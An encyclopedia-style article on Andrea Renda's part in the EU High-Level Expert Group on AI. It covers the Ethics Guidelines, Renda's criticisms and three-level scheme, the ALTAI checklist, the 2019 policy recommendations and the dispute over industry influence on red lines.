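# Andrea Renda and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

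## The expert group and Renda's place in it

Andrea Renda studies regulation and digital policy at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. From 2018 to 2020, Renda was one of about fifty members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, on AI ethics and policy. The group built its work around "Trustworthy AI", which it defined as lawful, ethical and robust AI. The Commission drew on that idea in the years before it proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, in April 2021. Because the group issued its texts collectively, Renda's individual contribution is hard to establish.

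### Origins and mandate

In October 2017 the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a policy paper, the Communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". Its strategy had three parts: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. The expert group was mainly part of the work on the ethical and legal framework.

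Many ethical principles for AI existed by then. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, mentions efforts in Denmark, Finland, the UK, Germany, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai. Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group from inside the Commission, thought this was good for debate but left companies unsure which principles applied to them across a single European market. The Commission wanted independent experts to write one European set. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) gives much the same reason and refers to an ethical level playing field across all member states.

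The European Commission opened its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* on 9 March 2018, before the strategy was published, and closed it a month later. It planned for up to 30 members but received nearly 500 applications, and on 14 June it named 52 experts from academia, business and civil society (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). In a slide for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52, counted 23 seats for companies (*AI at the service of society*, 2019). The group's size made its work harder. Smuha compares it with another Commission panel, on digital change in labour markets, which also had nine months to report but had only nine members and one report to write.

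Under the call, the group was to advise on the medium- and long-term challenges of AI, help the Commission reach a wider public, and propose ethics guidelines. In practice it had to write two documents: ethics guidelines for people who build, deploy or use AI systems, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments. The recommendations could include advice to pass new laws.

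Neither document was binding. The Commission had stated in the call that it was not obliged to follow up on the group's advice in any specific way, and Smuha puts the number of active Commission expert groups at around 700, few of which become the subject of a formal Communication. But on 8 April 2019, the day the group published its Ethics Guidelines, the Commission adopted a Communication that supported their seven key requirements. This is decent evidence that the group's work carried more weight than most such advice, though it doesn't show how much influence any one member had.

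### How the group worked

Under the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's digital policy department, DG CONNECT, convened the group's meetings, provided its secretariat and appointed the heads of its two working groups. The department could replace any member who missed two meetings in a row. At the first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018, its deputy director general announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, one of the members, would chair the group. Nozha Boujemaa led the working group on the guidelines, and Barry O'Sullivan led the one on the recommendations. Anything the working groups produced required adoption by the full group.

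By the Helsinki meeting on 8 and 9 October 2018, the group had divided its two documents into twelve sections, four for the guidelines and eight for the recommendations. Each section had a sub-group and two rapporteurs, who led the writing. According to the European Commission's slides for the meeting, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the rapporteurs had until 21 October to send their sections to Smuha at the Commission, who would then circulate a master version for comments. Two more rounds of writing followed, with deadlines in November and December. A sentence in the finished text could therefore have come from a contributor, a rapporteur, a vice-chair or someone who commented on the master version.

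The rules called for consensus as far as possible. If the group couldn't reach it, a simple majority could decide, and members who voted against or abstained could attach their reasons. Nobody used that right for the Ethics Guidelines, which Smuha reports every member signed after nine meetings in person. Köszegi, a professor of labour science in Vienna and a member of the group, described its discussions as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

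Outsiders could contribute through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission launched on the day it appointed the experts. Anyone could join, and the expert group acted as its steering committee. The Alliance had about a thousand members when the group first met and more than 2,700 by April 2019; the Commission later put the figure at over 4,000. Its most important use was consultation. The group released a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and took comments for six weeks, receiving responses from more than 500 commenters, both members of the Alliance and non-members. It published the final text with a summary of the criticisms and how it had dealt with them.

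The group's original timetable ended in the summer of 2019, but many members doubted that the practical checklist at the back of the guidelines was ready for use. They had hoped to test it on real cases first but had run out of time, so they proposed a pilot phase, and the Commission agreed. The pilot began on 26 June 2019 at the first assembly of the Alliance, which about 500 of its members attended. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, which fitted roughly within the two-year terms that the call had set for members. The mandate ended in July 2020. The Alliance continued without the group and held a second assembly, online, that October.

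AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, left the expert group in October 2018. The Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list, and the group finished with 50 experts, according to *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022).

The Commission counts four outputs:

- 8 April 2019: Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, with seven requirements for AI systems.
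- 26 June 2019: Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI, 33 in all.
- July 2020: Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the revised checklist, for self-assessment.
- July 2020: Sectoral Considerations on the Policy and Investment Recommendations, covering the public sector, healthcare, and manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

A short paper defining AI came out alongside the Ethics Guidelines, but the Commission does not list it as a separate deliverable.

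### Renda's background and status in the group

Renda came to the group from the study of regulation rather than from computer science or philosophy. The profile *Andrea Renda*, on the website of the think tank CEPS, lists a first degree in economics from Luiss in Rome, a master's in law and economics from Hamburg and a doctorate in the same field from Rotterdam. Renda's research covers competition and innovation policy, how governments design and evaluate rules, and the policy problems of new digital technologies. While the group was active, Renda was a senior research fellow at CEPS and headed its unit on global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. Renda became director of research later, in November 2023. Renda also taught at universities, including the College of Europe in Bruges, where his subjects as a visiting professor were the digital economy and competition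 policy.

This work already included AI. CEPS had a task force on the subject, and Renda wrote the book that summarises its work, according to the bookseller Bookbot's page *Andrea Renda*. The book came out in February 2019, between the draft of the Ethics Guidelines and the final version. It comments on the draft, so for a few months Renda was both a member of the group and a published commentator on its unfinished text. Renda also sat on an AI task force at Italy's Ministry of Economic Development.

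Renda's standing in the group depended on his type of membership, and the Commission's call offered three types. Type A members are individuals whom the Commission appoints "in a personal capacity". Type B members are individuals who represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, such as consumers' interests. Type C members are organisations, which choose their own representatives. These categories come from the horizontal rules, a 2016 decision that governs all the Commission's expert groups.

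Under those rules, members appointed in a "personal capacity", known as Type A members, must act independently and in the public interest. They speak for themselves and not on behalf of an employer. The Commission checks them for conflicts of interest. Type A applicants to the AI group had to file a declaration of interests to be considered, and members had to report any relevant change promptly. The rules do not bar outside ties, but members must disclose them so that the Commission can judge whether they amount to a conflict. This requirement is relevant to the Google-funded academic chair that Renda held.

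Renda was probably a Type A member, but the evidence is indirect. The College of Europe notice *Prof. Andrea Renda participated in the EU Commission High-Level Expert Group* describes Renda as personally appointed, which would be odd if CEPS had sent Renda as its representative. But the wording would fit Type B equally well, and the application form for Type C had a box for think tanks, so CEPS could have joined as an organisation. Neither the CEPS profile nor the minutes of the first meeting gives Renda's type.

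A declaration of interests in Renda's name would be strong evidence that he was a Type A applicant, since the call required one only from Type A applicants. In March 2026 a researcher asked the Commission for all the members' declarations, along with the files on their selection. The correspondence is on a public website under the title *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*. The Commission missed its extended deadline of 20 April and later sent several batches of attachments.

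### What the documents tie to Renda

The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list Renda among the members who attended on 27 June 2018, and the College of Europe's notice places Renda at the Helsinki meeting that October. In Helsinki, the sub-groups spent the first afternoon working on their sections. Members also met officials from national governments and had lunch with Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for digital policy.

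Renda does not seem to have held any office in the group, at least in 2018. The chair and both vice-chairs were other people. The Helsinki slides list the rapporteurs for all twelve sections by first name, and none is called Andrea. There is also no Andrea among the rapporteurs in the European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), for a meeting on 8 November. Twenty-one members shared the 24 rapporteur posts, so the role was not limited to a small inner circle. The section on regulation, the closest match to Renda's expertise, went to "Ursula & Cécilia", presumably Ursula Pachl and Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who are on the June attendance list.

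Renda could still have made a real contribution. The European Commission's Helsinki slides mention contributors to the sub-groups as well as rapporteurs but do not name the contributors, so he may have been one of them. The lists of rapporteurs also date from autumn 2018, more than six months before the group finished its recommendations, so roles may have changed by then.

Renda spoke publicly as a member of the group. A post under Renda's name on the Alliance's forum has both the CEPS title and membership of the group in the byline. In late 2019 Renda told the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs that the group would start revising its checklist on 16 December, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence evaluation list to reopen in mid December*. Renda also argued that Europe needed a permanent body to keep its knowledge of AI up to date, but did not know whether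 it should be a committee, a new agency or something else. Renda added that members were discussing among themselves an "institutional mechanism", a phrase they had chosen to avoid offending anyone. This is good evidence of what Renda thought about governance at the time, and it shows that the group was discussing the topic, but not who raised it first.

The group's own papers cannot fill that gap, because its deliberations were confidential under the rules of procedure and the minutes of the first meeting give members' remarks without names. One member wanted a legal framework to develop alongside the ethical one to protect consumers, while another wanted the strategy to concentrate on European competitiveness.

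The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) includes a passage in favour of "smart regulation", which means reviewing existing laws, working out what is missing, and using regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) to find the obstacles. This passage also cannot be attributed to Renda, although it is close to Renda's field. The report attributes views only to "some experts" or to nobody, and the people in the room included reserve-list candidates, outside specialists and Commission officials as well as members of the group. The group's best-known word, "trustworthy", cannot be traced to a named person either. At the workshop, "some experts" said they preferred it to "trusted". The slides in Helsinki still had "Trusted AI", and by December the draft guidelines had "Trustworthy AI".

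Smuha recalls that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. Renda's place at a think tank is therefore a poor guide to how Renda argued in private.

The signatures are not much better as evidence of Renda's own views. The group published its December 2018 draft, which survives in a repost as the AI HLEG's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". The first page of the final guidelines carries a similar caution that members support the document as a whole but do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. Renda's signature therefore shows that Renda found the text acceptable, but evidence of which parts Renda wanted or would have written differently has to come from what Renda published and said elsewhere.

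## The Ethics Guidelines and the assessment list

Renda's most detailed public comments on the group's work concern the draft Ethics Guidelines. He argued that the group had listed principles without separating those that legally bind developers from those that are only good practice. The final text of April 2019 addressed some of his objections. This is weak evidence that he influenced it, since others requested the same changes in some of the 500-odd comments in the public consultation.

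### The December 2018 draft

The group built its draft in three layers, from abstract principles to practical questions. It began with the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and derived ethical principles from them. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) uses human dignity as its example: if every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, and to do so they need enough information to give informed consent.

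The group settled on five principles: AI should do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed the first four for medical ethics. An academic project then grouped more than forty published AI principles under those four and added transparency, or "explicability", as a fifth. The group adopted all five because it wanted to converge on existing principles rather than write another list.

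The group derived ten requirements from the principles and listed them alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. The requirements were accountability, data governance, design for all, human oversight, non-discrimination, respect for human autonomy, respect for privacy, robustness, safety and transparency. The last layer was the assessment list, a set of questions on each requirement for developers to ask about their own systems.

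The AI HLEG knew that one set of rules would not suit every system. It noted that recommending songs does not raise the same concerns as recommending a critical medical treatment, and it promised to adapt the assessment list to particular uses in the final version. But the draft did not specify which requirements a company could relax, or when.

### Renda's objections to the draft

Renda (2019) set out his criticisms in *Artificial Intelligence*, the report of the CEPS task force he chaired. The task force met four times in 2018 and included academics, companies and EU officials. Renda wrote the report "in a personal capacity" but often presented a point as the task force's view. The report is therefore better evidence of what he was prepared to defend in public than of which ideas were originally his. He also had some inside knowledge, since he mentions an "Ethics hub" that the expert group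 was then discussing.

Renda welcomed the draft and thought its section on critical concerns was very useful. He objected mainly that the principles had no hierarchy. Some were constitutional principles of the EU, which everyone must obey, while others were good engineering practice or long-term policy goals. Because the group had mixed them together, a developer could not tell from the draft which forms of AI were lawful. He feared that the guidelines would repeat the vague lists that many other bodies had already published.

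He also thought that "do good" did not belong among the core principles. Most AI is part of ordinary commercial software, and Renda saw nothing wrong with that, since people who pursue a profit can benefit society without intending to. If designers had to aim at collective wellbeing, a company that built a system simply to make money would violate the principle. This reading is a little harsh, because the AI HLEG counted "value creation and wealth maximization" among the ways of doing good, which would include a lot of commercial software. But if almost any profitable product does good, the principle gives developers no guidance, which was Renda's more general complaint.

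Renda thought other provisions would either go too far or have no effect. The draft, for example, would give people a right to opt out of direct or indirect decision-making by AI. Renda pointed out that a patient could then ask a doctor not to use a particular piece of software, and a traveller could ask the same of a border guard. If the EU fully enforced this right, the result would be "massive over-regulation"; otherwise, the right would remain "wishful thinking". The danger of over-regulation was still hypothetical, because the guidelines were voluntary and Renda assumed they would stay that way.

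"Design for all" was the requirement that everyone should be able to use an AI system, whatever their age, disability or social status. Renda called this "disproportionate at best". Diagnostic tools for doctors and control systems for factories have expert users, so making them usable by the general public would add cost for little benefit. He accepted that the requirement could make sense for public services.

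On fairness, the group wanted the benefits and harms of AI to be "evenly distributed" but did not define a fair outcome or an acceptable level of bias. Renda used personalised pricing to show the difficulty. Economists often regard price discrimination as good for welfare because it can bring more people into a market. A developer could not tell from the draft whether it is unethical for an online shop to adjust its prices to how long a customer has been browsing.

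He saw a similar problem with explainability. Deep neural networks can be very accurate and still be "black boxes" whose decisions even their developers struggle to explain. Renda took the group's main message to be that only explainable AI is trustworthy, and he asked what status AI that can't be explained would have under EU law.

Renda thought the assessment list was too long and needed rewriting. Some members of his task force also thought the ten requirements overlapped. Renda said the "elephant in the room" was what would happen if a system failed to meet them.

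### Renda's three levels

Renda instead proposed sorting the principles by how binding they are. The levels are cumulative, so a system at the third level also has to satisfy the first two.

Level 1, "lawful AI", covers doing no harm, protecting people's integrity, security and privacy, respecting human dignity (including the right not to suffer discrimination), and protecting freedom and the democratic process. These principles are mandatory because they are rooted in EU law. Some have detailed legislation behind them, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Others rest on the EU's treaties and are harder for companies to interpret, but Renda thought a court could still declare a system unlawful for breaching them.

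Level 2, "responsible AI", consists of good practices that depend on the application: keeping AI complementary to humans, checking for problems at every stage of development, and making systems transparent and explainable. On human oversight, Renda preferred a general rule that some person must be responsible for whatever a system does, so that users have someone to seek redress from. He would require a human to take part in the decision itself only in certain fields.

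Level 3 is "sustainable AI", which fits the EU's longer-term policy goals. It includes "do good", a low carbon footprint, inclusive growth, decent work, education and the empowerment of women. Renda took most of these from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Companies could ignore level 3 in most cases, but the EU could insist on it for AI that public authorities buy or use.

At level 1, for example, the developer of a tool that reads hospital scans for signs of cancer must not design it to harm or discriminate against anyone. The tool also processes patients' data, so the GDPR applies, including its limits on fully automated decisions and its duty to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. At level 2, Renda considered a doctor in the loop "essential" for diagnosis. The developer should also check the training data, the algorithm and the results for bias, and give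 explanations that suit the tool's users. Level 3 would favour a tool that makes doctors better at their jobs over one that replaces them. Renda named healthcare as a sector where the EU might make level 3 compulsory, though only after a careful impact assessment.

A neural network that predicts when factory machines will break down would face much less difficulty. Suppose it uses no personal data and nobody can fully explain its predictions. Renda held that industrial systems need not be fully explainable to their users if clear liability rules apply when they cause harm. He also thought that requiring a human at every step of an automated supply chain could defeat the purpose of the automation. The factory system could therefore be lawful as it stood, but under the draft it was unclear whether it could count as trustworthy.

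This is an advantage of the scheme, but level 1 has a weakness. Renda based it largely on intent. A system designed to discriminate would be unlawful in itself, while one that discriminated by accident would only make its developer, vendor or distributor liable. He drew the line there to protect incentives to innovate. But much bias is accidental, and the AI HLEG had explained in the draft how it can come from skewed or incomplete data. If the cancer tool missed more tumours in one ethnic group because few of its training scans came from that group, the patients would have to discover the problem and seek compensation. Elsewhere in the chapter, Renda justified early checks on new technology partly by Europe's lack of a strong litigation culture, but he put those checks at level 2, where they are voluntary.

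### The final text of April 2019

In the final Ethics Guidelines, Trustworthy AI has three components (lawful, ethical and robust) instead of the draft's two, and robustness covers a system's social setting as well as its technology. The five principles became four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The ten requirements became seven. Six of them absorb all ten from the draft, and the group added a seventh on society and the environment. The table uses the sub-headings that Smuha lists for each requirement.

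| Requirement in the final text | What it covers | Draft requirements it absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, people's ability to make their own informed decisions, human supervision of the system | Human oversight; respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliable and reproducible results | Robustness; safety |
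| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, the quality and integrity of data, control over who can access it | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Records for tracing decisions, explanations, honest communication about what the system is and can do | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected | Non-discrimination; design for all |
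| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Effects on the environment, social life and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting and reducing harm, handling trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

The new "lawful" component is the closest parallel with Renda's scheme, in which level 1 has the same name. In the draft, the first component of Trustworthy AI, "ethical purpose", had combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. Smuha, however, attributes the split to comments on the draft. Many commenters had complained that it confused ethics with law, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. The group set up a small legal task force to fix this in the text. Smuha does not name its members, so it is unclear whether Renda was one of them.

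The group adopted the distinction Renda wanted but used it differently. He proposed a series of levels, and most systems could stop at the first. In the final Guidelines, each of the three components is "necessary but not sufficient", so a system that merely obeys the law is not trustworthy.

The group dropped "Do good" from the list of principles, as Renda had recommended, though much of its content survives in the requirement on societal and environmental wellbeing. Smuha names this principle as one of the most controversial points in the group's discussions. Other members were therefore arguing about it too, and the published record does not show whose arguments led the group to drop it.

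His objection to "design for all" also had some success. The requirement became a sub-heading on accessibility and universal design, and the final wording applies it "particularly in business-to-consumer domains", which gives professional and industrial tools more leeway. The group also softened its position on black boxes. How much explanation a system needs now depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. Where a full explanation is impossible, developers can use other measures such as traceability and audits. The factory system from the earlier example could meet this requirement.

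Renda had asked for guidance on trade-offs between principles as a fallback if the group would not change its structure. Several commenters asked for the same, according to Smuha, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Under the final text, developers should weigh conflicting principles openly, but some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

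The group never produced the hierarchy. It still treated all seven requirements as equally important and left their application to context. It also set no test for telling acceptable from unacceptable discrimination, so the online shop in Renda's example still could not tell whether its pricing was acceptable. The group did not adopt his idea of a list of prohibited uses either.

Renda's question about what happens when a system fails got only a partial answer. Under the guidelines, developers should not go ahead with a system whose conflicts they cannot resolve, but nobody checks whether they comply. Smuha defends the group on this point, noting that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that an expert group has no power to make law. This is a fair defence of the members, but it does not make the guidelines more effective. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, thought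 they were a useful starting point but would "never be sufficient" without enforcement and further safeguards.

The consultation also led to changes on points that Renda had not raised. The group dropped its aim of Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" because commenters wanted the framework to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it came from. Some critics said that only people can be trustworthy, and the group replied that it was applying the word to the people and processes around a system as well as to the technology. The commenters were as divided as the experts on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. Smuha recalls that the group argued about it until the last hour of its last meeting before adopting the text.

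### The pilot and ALTAI

The pilot of the assessment list was in line with Renda's recommendation of experiments to test the Guidelines, "in particular the assessment checklist". But the group had already planned in its December draft to try the list on real cases, so the idea did not depend on his report. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE and a co-rapporteur for the list, also supported the pilot. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called herself "a strong believer" in piloting policy.

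The pilot ran until 1 December 2019. Organisations could fill in an online survey or post their experience on the European AI Alliance, and the group also interviewed some of them in depth. According to the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI, more than 350 organisations tested the list and sent feedback.

The Commission's main finding from this feedback was that existing rules already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. Renda had wanted a similar sorting of the requirements from the start, and he too had put transparency and human oversight among those that the law mostly left open. He had concluded that they should stay voluntary in most settings, whereas the Commission used the same gap to argue for new rules.

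The European Commission released the revised list, ALTAI, in July 2020, both as a PDF and as a prototype web tool. ALTAI keeps the seven requirements and has a set of questions for each. The group suggests that a mixed team should answer them, including technical staff, lawyers and managers. Typical questions are:

- Could users come to rely on the system too much?
- Is there a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely?
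- Does the organisation explain the system's decisions to users, and does it check whether they understand?
- Does it have procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias?
- Could the system harm the environment?

Unlike the 2019 version, the list puts questions about fundamental rights before the seven requirements. An organisation has to consider, for example, whether its system could discriminate against people or affect children's rights. The group also made the list more flexible by letting users pick the questions relevant to their system and add others for their sector. This partly addresses Renda's complaint about length, although it also lets a company skip awkward questions.

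The web tool turns the answers into a chart of how well the organisation thinks it meets each requirement, and recommends improvements. A hospital using the cancer tool might score well on human oversight because a doctor reviews every scan, and badly on fairness because it has never compared the tool's error rates between groups of patients. ALTAI would flag the problem but not specify how large a difference in error rates is acceptable, or whether the hospital should stop using the cancer tool in the meantime.

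It is hard to tell how widely organisations use ALTAI, because they don't have to publish their answers or report them to anyone, and there is no public register of completed assessments. In much of the later research, academics apply the list to particular systems. Such studies can show whether the questions make sense in a given field, but not how many companies ask them or change a product as a result.

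## The policy recommendations and the dispute over industry influence

The Ethics Guidelines and the assessment list were voluntary, but the group could use its second main document, the Policy Recommendations of 26 June 2019, to ask for binding law. The group called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of people and asked policymakers to consider mandatory assessments for systems that could significantly affect human lives. Some members still thought companies had weakened the group's position on regulation and on "red lines", the uses of AI that the EU would ban. Renda had published his own list of uses to prohibit, but no source shows what position he took when the group argued about red lines. Journalists later questioned his independence because Google funded an academic chair he held at the time.

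### What the group recommended

The first half of the AI HLEG's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* covers how AI could benefit society at large, companies, the public sector and research. The second half covers the data and infrastructure, skills, regulation and money Europe would need to achieve those benefits. Many of the 33 recommendations have several parts. ALLAI, an organisation whose founders sat in the group, counts over a hundred separate proposals in an announcement with the same title as the report.

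A large share of the recommendations concern investment. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), a summary by lawyers at the firm Covington, the group wanted governments to earmark money for AI uptake, give small companies technical help, and fund more research, both fundamental and goal-directed. It also proposed "Sectoral Multi-Stakeholder Alliances" for industries of strategic importance to Europe. On skills, it recommended education, training and financial support.

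On data, the group asked for common standards so that organisations could combine their datasets, and for research into secure ways of sharing them, such as encryption. It suggested a scheme for people to donate their data for a specific purpose. It also wanted public bodies to consider a new contract clause requiring companies to hand back data that were of public interest and did not belong to them. A firm that managed a city's traffic lights, for example, might have to give the traffic data to the city.

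On regulation, the group wanted policymakers to first map and evaluate all the EU laws particularly relevant to AI. It thought data protection law might be both too strict and too weak. The rules could make it too hard for researchers to access public data, and the duties to be transparent and explain decisions did not apply to systems that use no personal data.

New laws would then be stricter for systems that could do more harm, an approach that Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* calls "risk-based AI governance". The expert group recommended that policymakers consider making a Trustworthy AI assessment a legal duty for systems with a potentially significant impact on human lives. A hospital that used AI to look for tumours might then be legally required to do the kind of assessment that ALTAI later offered on a voluntary basis.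 The maker of a system that predicts when factory machines will break down probably would not, unless a missed fault could injure someone. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, also lists proposals to develop ways of auditing AI systems, to consider certifying them, and to avoid giving them legal personality.

The recommendations on scoring and surveillance attracted the most attention. The group called for a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, but its wording on surveillance was looser. It said that governments and companies should refrain from "disproportionate and mass surveillance" and that surveillance for national security should have clear and strict rules, which implies that some of it would continue. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reports that the group also opposed lethal weapons. The group also wanted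 anyone who deploys an AI system that deals with people to disclose that it is not human, which JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) calls "mandatory self-identification".

Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, a copy of a report in The Verge, points out that companies were already using such methods to track their employees' productivity. It was unclear whether the group wanted the EU to ban that too.

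### Comparison with Renda's own proposals

Renda's CEPS Task Force report came out four months earlier and was partly meant for this document. The report's last 19 recommendations deal with future policy and investment. Renda started from the view that the EU needed "an evolution, rather than a revolution", because the task force had not found strong evidence that general laws, such as those on product liability and machinery, needed massive revision. The table compares the two texts where they are easiest to match.

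| Subject | Renda, February 2019 | AI HLEG, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Add questions about AI to the Commission's regular reviews of legislation | Map and evaluate all EU laws particularly relevant to AI |
| Duties on developers | Monitor self-regulation first, and consider stronger measures if it fails | Consider mandatory assessments for systems with a significant impact on human lives |
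| Certification | Not enough grounds for public certification or mandatory standards | Consider certification |
| Legal status of AI | Asks whether the law should treat AI like a product, an animal or an employee, among other options | No legal personality |
| Data protection | The GDPR can limit experiments even when users have consented; fund privacy-enhancing technology | Check whether the rules are too rigid for research; support encryption for data sharing |
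| Sectors | Try to lead in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and finance | Build alliances in strategic sectors |

The review of existing laws is the closest match, but it is poor evidence of Renda's influence because both this idea and regulatory sandboxes had already come up at the group's September 2018 workshop.

In Renda's version of the sandbox, companies would test a new business model or a new form of regulation in a secure setting before it could enter the market. He suggested randomised controlled trials as another way to test AI that raised ethical concerns. He also proposed "innovation deals", in which a developer could challenge an existing rule by showing that a different business model brought large benefits and still protected users well. He wanted the Commission to rely less on cost-benefit analysis when it compared options for regulation, and to give weight to fundamental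 rights and sustainability.

Renda went into most detail on liability. He wanted a form of strict liability for AI products and services, especially those sold to consumers, so that victims could get compensation without proving fault. The Commission would have to decide when a company is exempt, whether a victim's own carelessness reduces the payment, and whether one party, such as the seller of a self-driving car, should be responsible for compensating users. It would also need a rule for damage caused by several AI systems interacting, as in a stock market "flash crash". Renda also wanted companies to check that they could pay for the harm their systems might do. Those that could not would have to buy insurance or give up that use of AI. If insurance was too expensive for small firms, he thought there should be a mandatory, subsidised scheme.

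Renda proposed a "Mission IT", an institution or cluster of institutions that would lead European research on AI and related technologies, including their effects on society and education. It would build on existing networks of laboratories and could become part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. He also wanted clearer careers for researchers, visas for foreign talent, and digital literacy lessons in schools. The group shared his general aim of more money for research and skills. Metzinger wanted a different institution, a centre that would study the effects and ethics of AI and train experts who could revise the guidelines with less influence from industry.

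The two texts differ most on compulsion, where the group went further than Renda. He may have changed his mind or argued for more compulsion in private, but his report is not evidence that the stronger proposals came from him.

### Criticism of the recommendations

Fanny Hidvegi, a member of the group who worked for Access Now, said the document lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". Access Now objected in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the overriding aim was to get as many companies and public bodies as possible to use AI, as soon as possible. It thought the group should have paid more attention to precautions, but it welcomed the call to ban mass scoring, the proposed limits on biometrics (the use of physical traits to identify people) and the request for criteria for red lines.

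In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, an outside critic from the law faculty at University College London, found "significant deficits" in how the group had framed the problem and in whose expertise it had drawn on. He also argued that the group had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy. His references include studies of third-party tracking, in which a company collects data through code on other firms' websites and apps. Such a company's position depends on how much of the web and how many phones its code reaches. A rule against disproportionate surveillance could restrict what the company does with the data but would leave it in control of the infrastructure.

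This criticism also applies to Renda's report. Renda acknowledged that American and Chinese "tech giants" dominated consumer markets, but he advised against stricter rules on access to data, except where competition law already applied to dominant companies. He preferred voluntary data sharing within an industry, organised by the Commission or another body. Neither Renda nor the group appears to have published a reply to Veale.

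### The dispute over red lines

The best-known complaint about the group came from Metzinger. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, a repost of a Wired article from May 2019, he says the group asked him and another member to draft a list of AI uses the EU should prohibit. Their list included autonomous weapons and government social scoring systems like those being developed in China. Metzinger alleges that allies of the technology industry then persuaded the wider group not to draw any red lines.

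Metzinger gave more detail three years later in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). He said that after several meetings the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. According to Metzinger, industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." The group's draft guidelines, released in December 2018, listed the uses he had wanted to prohibit as examples of "critical concerns".

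A comment from Microsoft supports part of this account. The company had no seat in the group, but it belonged to the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which did. In the public consultation, Microsoft's head of EU government affairs praised the group for presenting these uses as "concerns" rather than "red lines". This confirms that the softer wording suited at least one large company, but Metzinger is the only source for the ultimatum. Companies did not get everything they wanted. Two members told EUobserver that Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the group's text, and that the other members refused.

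A threat to leave would plausibly have worked. Companies held slightly under half of the seats, too few to win a vote alone, but the group aimed for consensus, and guidelines without industry's support would have been much less useful to the Commission.

Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC made a similar complaint about the Policy Recommendations, telling EUobserver that the part on regulation "ended up being a rather watered-down part of the overall report". Pachl was in a good position to know, as she was probably co-rapporteur for that section with Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE, the group's most prominent public defender.

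Bonefeld-Dahl described the experts as "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group with members from all types of backgrounds". She told Wired that the group's work had been balanced and that Europe had to avoid the misuse of AI without stopping innovation. On the day the recommendations came out, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) again called the group "truly diverse". A Commission spokesperson pointed to the members' range of disciplines and views, and to the balance of gender and geography. All this may be true, but it does not address Metzinger's complaint, which was about what some members did to get their way.

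The group partly reversed itself in June 2019, when it recommended that the EU ban mass scoring. The December draft had treated the practice as a concern. Metzinger's account therefore explains the Ethics Guidelines better than it explains the group's work as a whole.

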